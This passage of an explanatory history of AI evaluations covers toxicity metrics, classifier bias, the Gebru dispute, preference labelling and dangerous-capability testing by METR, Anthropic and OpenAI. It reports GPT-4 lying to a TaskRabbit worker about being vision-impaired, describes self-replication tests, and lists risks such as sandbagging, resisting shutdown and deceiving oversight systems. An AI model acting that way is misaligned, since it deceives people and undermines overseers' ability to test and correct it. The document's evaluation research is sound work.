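| C | 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 | 0.70 | Yes |

$$\text{expected maximum toxicity}=\frac{0.70+0.40+0.70}{3}=0.60$$

$$\text{toxicity probability}=\frac{2}{3}\approx 0.67$$

Prompts A and C count the same on both measures, though the model produced toxic text in one of four tries on A and in every try on C. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual successor, adds the average toxicity score over all continuations, which is 0.28 for A and 0.63 for C.

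Both of the original measures also rise with the number of tries. For prompts that were not themselves toxic, GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 0.48 and GPT-3 one of 0.50. A reader could take this to mean that half of what GPT-2 wrote was toxic. If every prompt carried the same risk, a rate of only 2.6 percent per continuation would be enough:

$$1-(1-0.026)^{25}\approx 0.48$$

Since some prompts are riskier than others, the true average must be at least that high, but it could still be far below half. Measuring the worst of 25 tries makes sense for a product that will write millions of sentences, but the result is hard to compare with a score from a different number of tries. One method for making GPT-2's output less toxic brought the figure down to 0.17, the best result in the study, but it was so slow that Gehman and colleagues ran it only 10 times per prompt.

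Companies adopted the dataset quickly. Google used it in *GLaM* (2021), a report on its large language model. *GLaM* warned that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be too many for a real application.

### The classifier behind the score

Perspective API's developers built it to moderate online comments and trained it on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. It defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion, so a calm, polite paragraph telling someone to stop taking their insulin could score close to zero. Gehman and colleagues needed an automatic tool because they scored more text than people could have read. Because publishers needed to moderate comments, rudeness was already easy to measure before anyone wanted to measure it in a language model.

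The tool also worked less well on text by GPT-2 than on text by people. The researchers compared its scores with their own judgments on 100 samples of each, and agreement was 80 percent for GPT-2's text and 88 percent for people's.

Gehman and colleagues cite several earlier studies showing that toxicity classifiers overestimate toxicity in text that mentions a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man", and in text in African American English. This is partly because the classifiers relied on individual words. Slurs are often abusive, but people also use reclaimed slurs among friends, and a classifier can learn to treat a word that often appears in insults as an insult itself. The human labels used to train the classifiers were not neutral either, because what people consider hateful depends partly on who they are.

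Filters built on the same idea could remove those groups from a model's training text. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues studied C4, a huge collection of web pages from which Google had deleted every page containing a word on a public list of obscenities and slurs. They estimated that the list had removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with about 6 percent in white American English. Gehman and colleagues had tried using the same list to stop GPT-2 from producing toxic text, but it lowered the toxicity probability for nontoxic prompts only from 0.48 to 0.43.

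A falling toxicity score could therefore mean that a model had become less abusive, or that it had stopped writing about gay people. Gehman and colleagues warned about this bias and checked how much it affected their results, but *PolygloToxicityPrompts* still relied on Perspective in 2024. Labs now more often have another language model grade replies against a written policy, as OpenAI did in its simulated conversations. This lets them score many more kinds of failure, although the grader may have its own biases.

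### The dispute over "Stochastic Parrots"

By 2020 Gebru was one of the leaders of Google's Ethical AI team. That autumn she, several colleagues and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" The title compares a language model to a parrot that repeats what it hears without understanding it. The paper discussed the environmental impact of ever-larger models, the biases they absorb from the internet, and ways to reduce those risks, according to SouthGATV's *How one employee's exit shook Google and the AI industry*. Google was then using its own language model in its search engine.

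Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper. She objected, and on December 2, 2020 she announced that the company had fired her.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's version in an email to staff. He wrote that the team had shared the paper only a day before the conference deadline, although internal review needs two weeks, AI News (2021) reported. He said reviewers then found that it "ignored too much relevant research", including work showing that some of the problems could be reduced. According to VentureBeat, Dean also wrote that Gebru had said she would leave unless Google met her conditions, and that Google had accepted her resignation.

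Gebru denied that she had resigned. According to Fortune (2020), she said that managers dismissed her immediately over a message to an internal email list for women and their allies, telling her it was "inconsistent with the duties of a manager". In the message, she had accused Google of paying lip service to diversity. Her supporters also disputed the account of the review. Information Age reported that 28 colleagues had given feedback on the paper. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google scientist, said that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people signed a letter of protest.

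Whether Google applied a special standard to an unwelcome paper matters more here than whether she resigned or was fired. Le Roux's experience suggests that it did, but he was one scientist, and reviewers have more reason to check the coverage of a survey than of a technical paper. A record of how often Google's reviewers demanded more citations in papers favorable to its products would be better evidence. Without one, it is unclear whether the company was protecting its business or a manager thought the paper was one-sided.

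Dean also complained that it did not help to describe risks without offering ways to mitigate them. Reviewers who applied that as a rule would favor work on harms that already have a technical remedy, such as the gaps in "Gender Shades", over work on harms whose main remedy might be to build a smaller model or none at all. The paper appeared at a conference in March 2021 anyway. By then Margaret Mitchell, who led the team with Gebru, had lost her job at Google too.

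### Preference labels for "helpful" and "harmless"

Chatbots needed a broader test than toxicity, because an assistant can be useless or dangerous without being rude. In April 2022 Anthropic described one in which crowd workers talked to a model that offered two replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. In others they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and chose the more harmful one. Anthropic left the workers largely free to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

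Researchers then trained a second model to give each reply a score *r* that predicts people's choices:

$$P(\text{people prefer A to B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1, people should prefer A about 73 percent of the time. The chatbot then learns to write replies that score highly. OpenAI had described a similar method a month earlier. It tested its model on RealToxicityPrompts and found that the model produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when both were instructed to be respectful.

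The labels covered far more kinds of failure than a comment filter could, since a worker can object to anything. But each label recorded only which of two replies was worse, not how bad either one was, so comparing two dangerous answers produced the same kind of label as comparing two harmless ones. The labels also depended on who gave them, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers only about 63 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. A chatbot could also do well on harmlessness by refusing to answer, as Anthropic acknowledged. In December 2022, Anthropic published a method that replaced the human labels for harmlessness with judgments by a model following a short list of written principles.

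BBQ, which researchers at New York University introduced in 2021, is a successor to the early bias tests, but it may not measure bias. It consists of questions about pairs of people. In one, an old man and a young man are trying to book a taxi by phone, and the question is which of them finds the phone difficult. Unless the story gives the answer, the correct reply is that nobody can tell. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score that companies report for new models. The paper examined BBQ's construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure, by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing the rankings.

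BBQ accuracy ranked models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did, though it should agree with other bias tests if it measures bias. Safety tests meant to measure the same thing often ranked models quite differently, and in some cases tests that shared a format, such as multiple choice, agreed more than tests that shared a subject. Desai and colleagues caution that two bias tests can disagree because they define bias in different and equally reasonable ways. That caution applies less to BBQ's resemblance to reasoning tests, because a model that reads the story more carefully will notice more often that it doesn't contain the answer. A company could therefore improve its only published bias score by training its model to read more carefully, even if the model treated people no more fairly.

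## 2022–2024: Tests for dangerous capabilities and the people who designed them

Tests for bias and toxicity score the text that a model writes. In 2022 a few researchers began testing whether a model had abilities that could contribute to a disaster, such as a deliberately started epidemic or an AI system that nobody can shut down. Within two years, several leading labs routinely ran these dangerous-capability evaluations as part of major releases. Many of the people who designed the evaluations belonged to a small community that had worried about AI catastrophe for years. The choice of tests could therefore reflect how large the dangers are, or what the people who happened to be involved already worried about.

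### The first tests

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, set up a team called ARC Evals, which later became the independent organization METR. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the team early access to GPT-4 and Claude. In a description of its work reproduced by Longterm Wiki, METR says that before a lab releases a large new system, someone should check whether the system is capable of potentially catastrophic activities. If it is, METR says, the lab should have to give strong guarantees that the system won't carry them out. The team worked mostly on the checking, and particularly on autonomous replication, which is an AI system's ability to survive on a rented server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself.

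METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (March 2023) reported that neither GPT-4 nor Claude seemed able to replicate on its own, though both could do parts of the job. In one trial, GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. With some help from the researchers, it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment.

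Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) published a fuller report that summer, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They tested four simple agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them act on a computer, on 12 tasks. These included finding a password in a set of files, which was easy, and tricking a named person into giving up their login details, which was hard. The agents completed only the easiest tasks and made some progress on the others. Kinniment and colleagues warned that these results could not rule out success by the next generation of models. In announcing the report, ARC Evals called it a pilot study for the tests that safe development would need.

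In May 2023 Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and 20 co-authors, including Christiano and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, published "Model evaluation for extreme risks". It listed nine dangerous capabilities, among them cyberattacks, deception, persuasion, acquiring weapons and spreading to other computers. It also distinguished capability tests, which measure what a model can do, from alignment tests, which measure what it tends to do. The paper recommended treating a model as highly dangerous if it could cause extreme harm, assuming that either its user was malicious or the model itself had harmful aims.

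That September, Anthropic (2023) made this idea company policy in its first Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy covered only catastrophic risks, which it defined as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. It would not cover a chatbot that did minor harm to thousands of people. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarizes the original commitment as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI published its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, three months after Anthropic's first.

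### From a feared attack to a required safeguard

Anthropic's policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle germs. The table shows the five decisions needed to get from a feared harm to a safeguard, for the replication test in the 2023 policy and for a biological test that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

| Decision | Replication | Biological weapons |
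|---|---|---|
| Threat model (who or what does the harm, and how) | A model copies itself to servers outside its developer's control | Someone with basic technical training uses a model to prepare an attack |
| Capability threshold | Early signs of the ability to replicate | Significant help in making or obtaining such a weapon and using it |
| Proxy task (a safe stand-in) | A short list of programming and hacking tasks | Writing a plan to acquire a weapon, with the model or with only the internet |
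| Cut-off score | Success on half of the tasks | Five times the average score of the internet-only group |
| Required safeguard | ASL-3 security and limits on use | ASL-3 security and limits on use |

The biological test is called an uplift trial because it measures how much a model adds to what people could do without it. That comparison partly answers the common criticism that instructions for making biological weapons were online long before chatbots. If the internet were enough, people with the model would score about the same as people without it.

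Each decision depends on judgment, and outsiders have had particular trouble making sense of the cut-off. The internet-only group averaged 25 percent, and five times that is

$$5\times 25\% = 125\%$$

Ho and Berg point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025) that Anthropic's system card did not give the scale's range. If the scale stops at 100 percent, the largest possible ratio is four, and no model could reach the cut-off.

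People using Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, about 2.5 times the internet-only score. Although that ratio was half the cut-off, Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards. It called the step precautionary and said that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Unlike NASA's managers before the Challenger launch, the company treated a lack of proof as a reason for caution. The decision cost Anthropic some money and caused some inconvenience, but it did not stop the model's release.

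### What the biology tests measured

Ho and Berg of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, examined what eight labs had published about their tests for biological risk. The most common kind was a benchmark, by which they mean a set of closed questions that a computer grades. Benchmarks made up about 40 percent of the biological tests at Anthropic, 50 percent at OpenAI and 80 percent at Google DeepMind. These percentages are based on few tests. Anthropic reported ten for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI four for its o3 and o4-mini models, so adding or dropping one could noticeably change either lab's share.

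Three benchmarks came up most often, and two of them were poorly suited to testing for dangerous capabilities. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy was meant to help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous facts, and many of its questions resemble those in a science quiz. One part of LAB-Bench, a test for biology research assistants, has the model find an error added to a published laboratory procedure, but a real attacker could read the correct version. Labs had adopted existing tools, as toxicity researchers had done with a program for moderating comments.

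The Virology Capabilities Test was a better fit because its questions concern practical problems that arise in virus laboratories, including some that people usually learn to solve only by experience. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties, and by mid-2025 the best models scored higher.

Ho and Berg argued that a low score on such tests is more informative than a high one. A model that can't answer textbook questions is unlikely to help an attacker much, but one that answers them all might still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience. Skeptics of the biological threat stress manual skill and access to a laboratory, which the published tests hardly covered. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that models could help amateurs build a weapon. They still thought Anthropic's precautions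 were largely justified, because the tests had not ruled out the danger.

They also called for trials in real laboratories. In the summer of 2025, the research organization Active Site ran one with 153 novices, who attempted harmless tasks that together resembled the work of building a virus. About 5 percent of those with AI models completed the core sequence, compared with about 7 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The result supports the skeptics, but only for models from mid-2025, and newer models may help more. Because so few people finished, the trial could also have missed a moderate benefit.

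Labs built tests for biological risk even though it is hard to measure. Researchers can't ethically stage the event they want to study, the substitutes for it are doubtful, and a proper trial takes months and well over a hundred volunteers. Difficulty alone therefore can't explain why labs left other failures untested. The severity of the possible harm better explains why they chose biology, but it should have led labs with similar models to run similar tests. Ho and Berg could find no published information on biological testing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Some of these labs may have tested in private or judged their models too weak to be dangerous. If not, the difference between them and Anthropic probably reflects what each company rewards and whom it hires.

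### The community behind the tests

Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues studied some of these people in "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (2024). An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of producing and judging knowledge. The AI safety community grew partly out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour, and out of longtermism, the view that the welfare of far-future people should weigh heavily in today's decisions.

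In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, a podcast interview, Ahmed described how the research began. Her team looked first at the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, to find out who worked on AI safety. The fund closed when Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt in November 2022. The team also examined 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization with a large job board. The published study analyzes four channels through which the community's ideas spread:

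- **Online communities.** Members discuss research on forums such as LessWrong, and career advisers direct newcomers toward jobs in AI safety.
- **Forecasting.** Members estimate when powerful AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a disaster.
- **Research papers.** Members often post these online without waiting for outside review, so others can build on them within days.
- **Prize competitions.** Funders pay for work on questions they choose. In 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its own estimates of AI risk, in either direction.

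The paper describes a hypothetical computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the forums, takes a job building language models and spends evenings on safety research. If such a student later designs a lab's tests, the dangers listed on the forums could become the ones the lab tests for, without any manager choosing them. That would fit Douglas's account of institutions.

However, Ahmed and colleagues did not trace any particular test to a forum or a forecast. They also deliberately left out other communities, such as AI ethics. Virologists and civil engineers also have their own meetings, prizes and career paths, so the study can't show that AI safety is unusually closed. Ahmed is openly skeptical of the field's claims, though she described most of the people she interviewed as very earnest. Some of them didn't consider themselves effective altruists.

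According to Ahmed, people drawn to the field had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI labs. METR also hired people from 80,000 Hours and from funders linked to effective altruism, such as Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder. These examples don't cover everyone who designs evaluations, and neither source compares evaluators with the rest of the AI industry.

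The early tests match these backgrounds. All 12 of METR's tasks take place on a computer, where a programmer can set them up and check the result. But labs also brought in other experts when the threat required it. In July 2023 Anthropic reported that it had spent more than 150 hours testing its models with biosecurity specialists. Labs could have recruited clinical psychologists too. As in Eden's account of the Air Force, they seem to have chosen the goal first and then hired experts to suit it.

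### Safety and ethics as separate fields

"Gender Shades" and "Stochastic Parrots" belong to a field usually called AI ethics, which studies discrimination, surveillance, labor conditions and other harms that are already happening. Some researchers in the field argue that speculation about future catastrophe takes money and attention from people whom AI is hurting now. Some safety researchers reply that demands for "justice" are too vague for an engineer to act on.

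Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They collected 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords to label each one as safety, ethics or mixed. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within a group. Chains of co-authors linking the two groups were also rarer than chance would predict. Chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9 percent of pairs of safety and ethics authors, compared with 21.5 percent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

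Their claim that the few links between the groups are fragile is weaker. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lay on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains between the groups, but the figure was still 86.4 percent with shuffled labels. Almost any network of co-authors depends on a few very busy people. The division also looks less complete among individual researchers, since 51 percent of the authors with two or more papers had matched keywords from both lists.

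In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared AI ethics and AI safety research using 3,550 titles and abstracts. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harms that had already occurred, and safety papers with anticipating the risks of new capabilities. Researchers in both fields worried about transparency, reproducible results and weak governance. The comparison isn't quite even, because the ethics papers came from two conferences while many of the safety papers came from the websites of labs and research groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also describe a polite arrangement in which one team handles fairness and the other handles alignment. This avoids arguments, but problems that belong partly to both can be neglected.

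Whether the fields should be separate depends partly on what "AI safety" means. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, compare three definitions. The broadest, the Safety Conception, includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. The Catastrophic Conception includes only work on disasters that future systems might cause, and the Engineering Conception includes only work that uses the methods of safety engineering. They argue that many researchers endorse the broadest definition when asked but follow a narrower one in practice.

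Harding and Kirk-Giannini give two reasons for the broad definition. First, it explains why so many kinds of work belong together. Bomb instructions and hate speech were both in a model's training text, so the model produces them for much the same reason. Second, the definition should prevent more harm, because funders and officials would judge each project on its merits instead of excluding some in advance. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that labs should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

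One worry is that the broad definition would draw resources away from preventing catastrophe. Its supporters answer that this work will still come first if it prevents the most harm. But the ranking would depend on how a lab weighted different harms. A separate budget for catastrophe avoids this problem by protecting work on unlikely disasters from the daily pressure of customer complaints. The same argument could support a separate budget for psychological harm.

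### The case for putting catastrophe first

Suppose that advanced models create a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of an attack that kills ten million people. The expected toll is

$$\frac{1}{100{,}000}\times 10{,}000{,}000=100\text{ deaths a year}$$

In almost every year, nobody dies from this kind of attack, so there are no complaints, lawsuits or worried doctors to prompt a test. A company that waited for evidence of harm would do nothing until an attack happened.

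Now suppose that bad medical advice from the same models also kills 100 people a year, one at a time. The expected tolls are equal, but the lab still has a reason to test for the attack first. The medical deaths leave evidence, so the lab might correct its model after the tenth, but correcting the model after an attack wouldn't undo the deaths. Testing before release is therefore most valuable for harms that a company can't notice and repair once the product is in use. This is a stronger defense of the labs' priorities than size alone, because it applies even when the catastrophe's expected toll is no larger.

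This reasoning has limits. A lab should compare how much harm each test would prevent, rather than how much harm exists. Suppose biological attacks and bad medical advice each cause 100 expected deaths a year. If a biology test and the safeguards that follow it would cut the risk of an attack by 10 percent, they would save 10 expected lives a year. If a test of medical advice would halve the deaths from bad advice, it would save 50. Some everyday harms, such as those that build up slowly, are also hard to notice after release.

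### Numbers that nobody can check

No one has a record of AI-assisted epidemics from which to calculate the 1 in 100,000. Critics of the field object that such figures are guesses presented as measurements, and the result depends heavily on them. Suppose that three experts put the yearly chance at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, and a manager gives each estimate equal weight:

$$\frac{10^{-3}+10^{-5}+10^{-7}}{3}\times 10^{7}\approx 3{,}400\text{ deaths a year}$$

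The middle expert's estimate alone would have given 100. Nearly all of the 3,400 comes from the most pessimistic expert, so the choice of experts can determine the priority before anyone runs a test. If the experts all come from one community, the probabilities used in the calculation reflect that community's culture.

Defenders can reply that if a lab refuses to estimate the risk and leaves the attack out of its plans, it is in effect using an estimate of zero, as the war planners did with fire. Other industries also set limits for accidents too rare to have much of a record. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* compares Anthropic's first policy with limits on societal risk that range from 0.01 percent a year down to 0.00000001 percent, and judges that the policy probably allowed more risk than the loosest of them. The example attack's 0.001 percent falls within that range. On this view, Anthropic's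 catastrophic thresholds were too lax, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that labs exaggerate catastrophe.

The reply justifies making an estimate, but a single number can still mislead. A manager could instead check whether the same test ranks first under all three experts' figures. If it does, their disagreement doesn't change which test ranks first. If it ranks first only under the most pessimistic figure, the lab should say that it is relying on that expert.

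### Who checks the evaluators

Transformer's article argues that AI safety researchers who share funders, forums and often homes can mistake agreement among friends for evidence. It cites language researchers who complain that newcomers reinvent existing methods because they ignore the mainstream literature. Safety researchers defend this way of working as faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the quickest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI.

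The community is also less uniform than it can seem. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* and found more opposition to the standard views than expected. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, so the community's money no longer comes mostly from one circle of donors. Neither point fully answers the objection, because experts can disagree about how an AI takeover would happen while all assuming that takeover is the danger to study, and new government institutes may hire the same people.

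Outside evaluators also depend on the companies they evaluate. The developer decides whether they get a model before release, for how long and under what confidentiality terms. METR takes no payment from labs, according to Longterm Wiki, but it uses donated computing credits. An evaluator who publishes a damaging result risks losing access to the next model. Ho and Berg still trust third parties more, because a lab has a reason to test itself lightly and avoid delays, but they note that outside groups often can't test the newest models before release.

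Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* describes an incentive that works in the opposite direction. Frightening results about what a model can do attract journalists and advertise the model as powerful, so developers have reason to feature them. Tests of how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use get less attention, because misbehavior makes nearly as good a headline at a rate of 1 percent as at 50 percent. This could help explain why labs have concentrated on capabilities. A simpler, technical reason is that a few successes are enough to show an ability, whereas estimating a rate takes a large, realistic sample.

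Leicht also worries that everyone is learning to ignore alarming results because they have so rarely changed a release, much as NASA learned to accept damaged O-rings. Some campaigners who want to ban superintelligent AI call evaluations harmful, because outsiders have to prove a model dangerous when companies should have to prove it safe. Defenders reply that lawmakers can't require a test that nobody has developed. Anthropic's 2025 decision to add safeguards because of inconclusive results is some evidence for the defenders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for published risk reports and external reviewers. Leicht proposes that each evaluation end with a recommendation, from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations", so that people can later check whether the warning was right.

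## 2023–2026: Which risks are on the official lists, and how persuasion came off and returned

A lab that puts a danger on its formal list of risks commits to testing for it and sometimes to holding back a model. OpenAI added persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe or do, to its list in December 2023 and removed it in April 2025. That July the European Union named harmful manipulation as a risk that developers should assess, and in May 2026 OpenAI listed persuasion again in a different document. Difficulty of measurement alone cannot explain these changes, because persuasion did not become harder to measure and then easier again.

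### Persuasion as a tracked category

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed four tracked risk categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. OpenAI rated each model "low", "medium", "high" or "critical" in every category. It could release a model only if the rating with safeguards in place was medium or below.

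A model was rated low for persuasion if its writing was about as convincing as a poor article, and medium if it matched a typical newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. A model rated high matched a "country-wide change agent" who could dramatically affect an election, and one rated critical could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI argued that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, such as canvassing people one at a time, and that a model could do that work at almost no cost. The category also covered deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up secrets or access).

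OpenAI described the four categories as the smallest set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It also argued that dividing the risks this way let specialists build tests for their own fields, and that a short list was easier to run. It wrote that the list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", categories of risk not yet identified.

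OpenAI then tested its major models for persuasion for more than a year. In August 2024 it rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion and low in the other three categories, so persuasion was the category in which the model came closest to a rating that would have stopped its release. GPT-4o's articles were no more persuasive than human-written ones overall, but they did better in three of 12 comparisons.

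### The five criteria

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this list with a general rule. It would track a capability only if the resulting risk met five criteria:

1. **Plausible.** Someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** The harm could kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or do economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
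4. **Net new.** People could not already cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it once it has begun.

Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement qualified for tracking. OpenAI moved several other dangers to a new list called Research Categories, for capabilities that might cause severe harm but did not yet qualify, and left persuasion off both lists.

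OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that the company would handle persuasion through rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of misuse. In the framework itself, OpenAI said it thought many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole, and mentioned its support for state laws on identifying AI-made content. It also planned to keep studying its models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effects on emotional well-being. But the framework was for severe harms as OpenAI had defined them, and the risks of persuasion "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". OpenAI did not assess persuasion against each of the five criteria, though the reference to its definition of severe harm suggests that severity mattered most in leaving persuasion out.

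Outsiders disagreed about the decision. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quoted Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that fights AI-manipulated media. He wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies downgrading risks just as their models approached them. An anonymous AI safety researcher thought the change was reasonable, because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer danger than a chemical attack.

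The commercial explanation has a weakness, because OpenAI did not have to drop persuasion to release a very persuasive model. Under the 2023 rules, a High rating for persuasion would have blocked a release, but the 2025 revision let OpenAI release a model rated High in any category if it had sufficient safeguards. Dropping persuasion did spare OpenAI the tests and the safeguards that a High rating would have required.

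The duties that come with tracking a capability can be burdensome. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had already begun to monitor all use of Astra with tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), such monitoring increases the computing power needed for the monitored work by roughly 20 percent. A capability outside the tracked categories does not trigger these duties.

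### Persuasion, slow harm and nuclear weapons

OpenAI has not published its reasoning for each criterion, so most of the judgments in this table are inferences. "Slow harm" here means something like a chatbot leaving lonely people more isolated over many months.

| Criterion | Persuasion | Slow harm | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes for elections, less clearly for mass deaths | Yes | Doubtful, because of the physical barriers |
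| Measurable | Yes, in trials with people | Yes, but it takes months | Not fully outside classified work |
| Severe | Doubtful under OpenAI's definition | Possible with enough users | Yes |
| Net new | Partly, since propaganda is old but cheap personal conversation is new | Partly | Unclear |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Sometimes | Usually not | Yes |

An invented election shows why persuasion does badly on severity. Ten million people vote, and one candidate leads by 100,000. The rival's campaign gets a chatbot to talk with two million voters, and 3 percent of them switch sides. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by

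$$2\times 2{,}000{,}000\times 0.03=120{,}000\text{ votes}$$

and the result is reversed. Nobody has died and no property is damaged. OpenAI's definition counts deaths, grave injuries and dollars, so a stolen election registers only if it later causes one of those. OpenAI could reply that a real campaign would struggle to get two million people into a long conversation, that the effect might fade before polling day, and that the other side would have chatbots too. Those are good reasons to think the danger smaller than it looks. They are arguments about evidence, though, and the definition would exclude the election even if all of them were wrong.

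Researchers can measure the effect itself. To detect a rise in support from 50 to 53 percent with the usual statistical confidence, a trial needs about

$$\frac{16\times 0.5\times 0.5}{0.03^2}\approx 4{,}400$$

people in each of two groups. That is expensive, but it is well within the means of a company like OpenAI. Goldman and Kahn mention a study by researchers at Cornell and MIT that found conversations with a chatbot effective at getting people to question conspiracy theories. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, several of them at the British government's AI institute, published a much larger experiment, with nearly 77,000 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. They found that methods which made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate.

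People who agree to take part in these trials may be easier to persuade than voters who distrust the messenger, and a shift of opinion on a survey doesn't necessarily change how someone votes. But the trials directly observe people changing their minds, while the tests for biological weapons, which OpenAI kept, rely on stand-ins such as written questions about laboratory work. If those tests are good enough to measure biological risk, persuasion can be measured too.

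Slow harm can pass the severity test. OpenAI's definition does not require the deaths or injuries to happen together, so if a billion people use a chatbot and it gravely injures one in 100,000 of them, the total is 10,000. The last criterion is harder to meet, because a company can change its model after the first hundred injuries, so the other 9,900 are not inevitable. The same reasoning supports testing for catastrophes first, but it is sound only if somebody measures harm well enough after release to count the first hundred injuries. Otherwise, a harm that was easy to correct will continue as though it were irremediable.

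Nuclear weapons were on the 2023 list, but OpenAI later removed them. It explained that building one takes classified knowledge, fissile material and specialized equipment, and that nobody can fully study the risk "outside a classified context". It also thought that nuclear risks were probably much more severe than radiological ones. OpenAI thus stopped tracking the danger with perhaps the worst outcome partly because outsiders can't test for it. It continued to check that its models refuse dangerous requests about weapons, and it promised to consult the US government about stronger safeguards.

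Other companies have found ways around the secrecy. In 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that looks after nuclear weapons. The next year the two announced a program for detecting worrying conversations about nuclear technology, which sorted test conversations correctly 96 percent of the time. The program recognizes dangerous requests but does not measure how much a model could help, so working with a partner that had the right clearance made only part of the problem measurable.

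### A danger for which nobody has built a test

The criterion that a risk be measurable is easy to defend for a list that can block a launch. Without a test, people at the launch meeting would have to argue from impressions, and a manager in a hurry could call any model safe. The wording is also fairly generous, since OpenAI only has to be able to construct a test, not already have one.

But someone has to spend money to find out whether a test is possible. If money goes mainly to risks on the tracked list, a risk without a test stays off the list, gets little money, and so remains without a test. The same thing happened to American research on fire damage from nuclear weapons.

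The Research Categories are OpenAI's answer to this problem. For each one the company promised to work out how the harm might happen, to develop better ways to measure it and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and can recommend changes. The list had five entries in 2025:

- **Long-range Autonomy:** carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it.
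- **Sandbagging:** performing differently on a test than in real use, for instance by deliberately doing badly.
- **Autonomous Replication and Adaptation:** surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown.
- **Undermining Safeguards:** deceiving or sabotaging the systems that watch the model.
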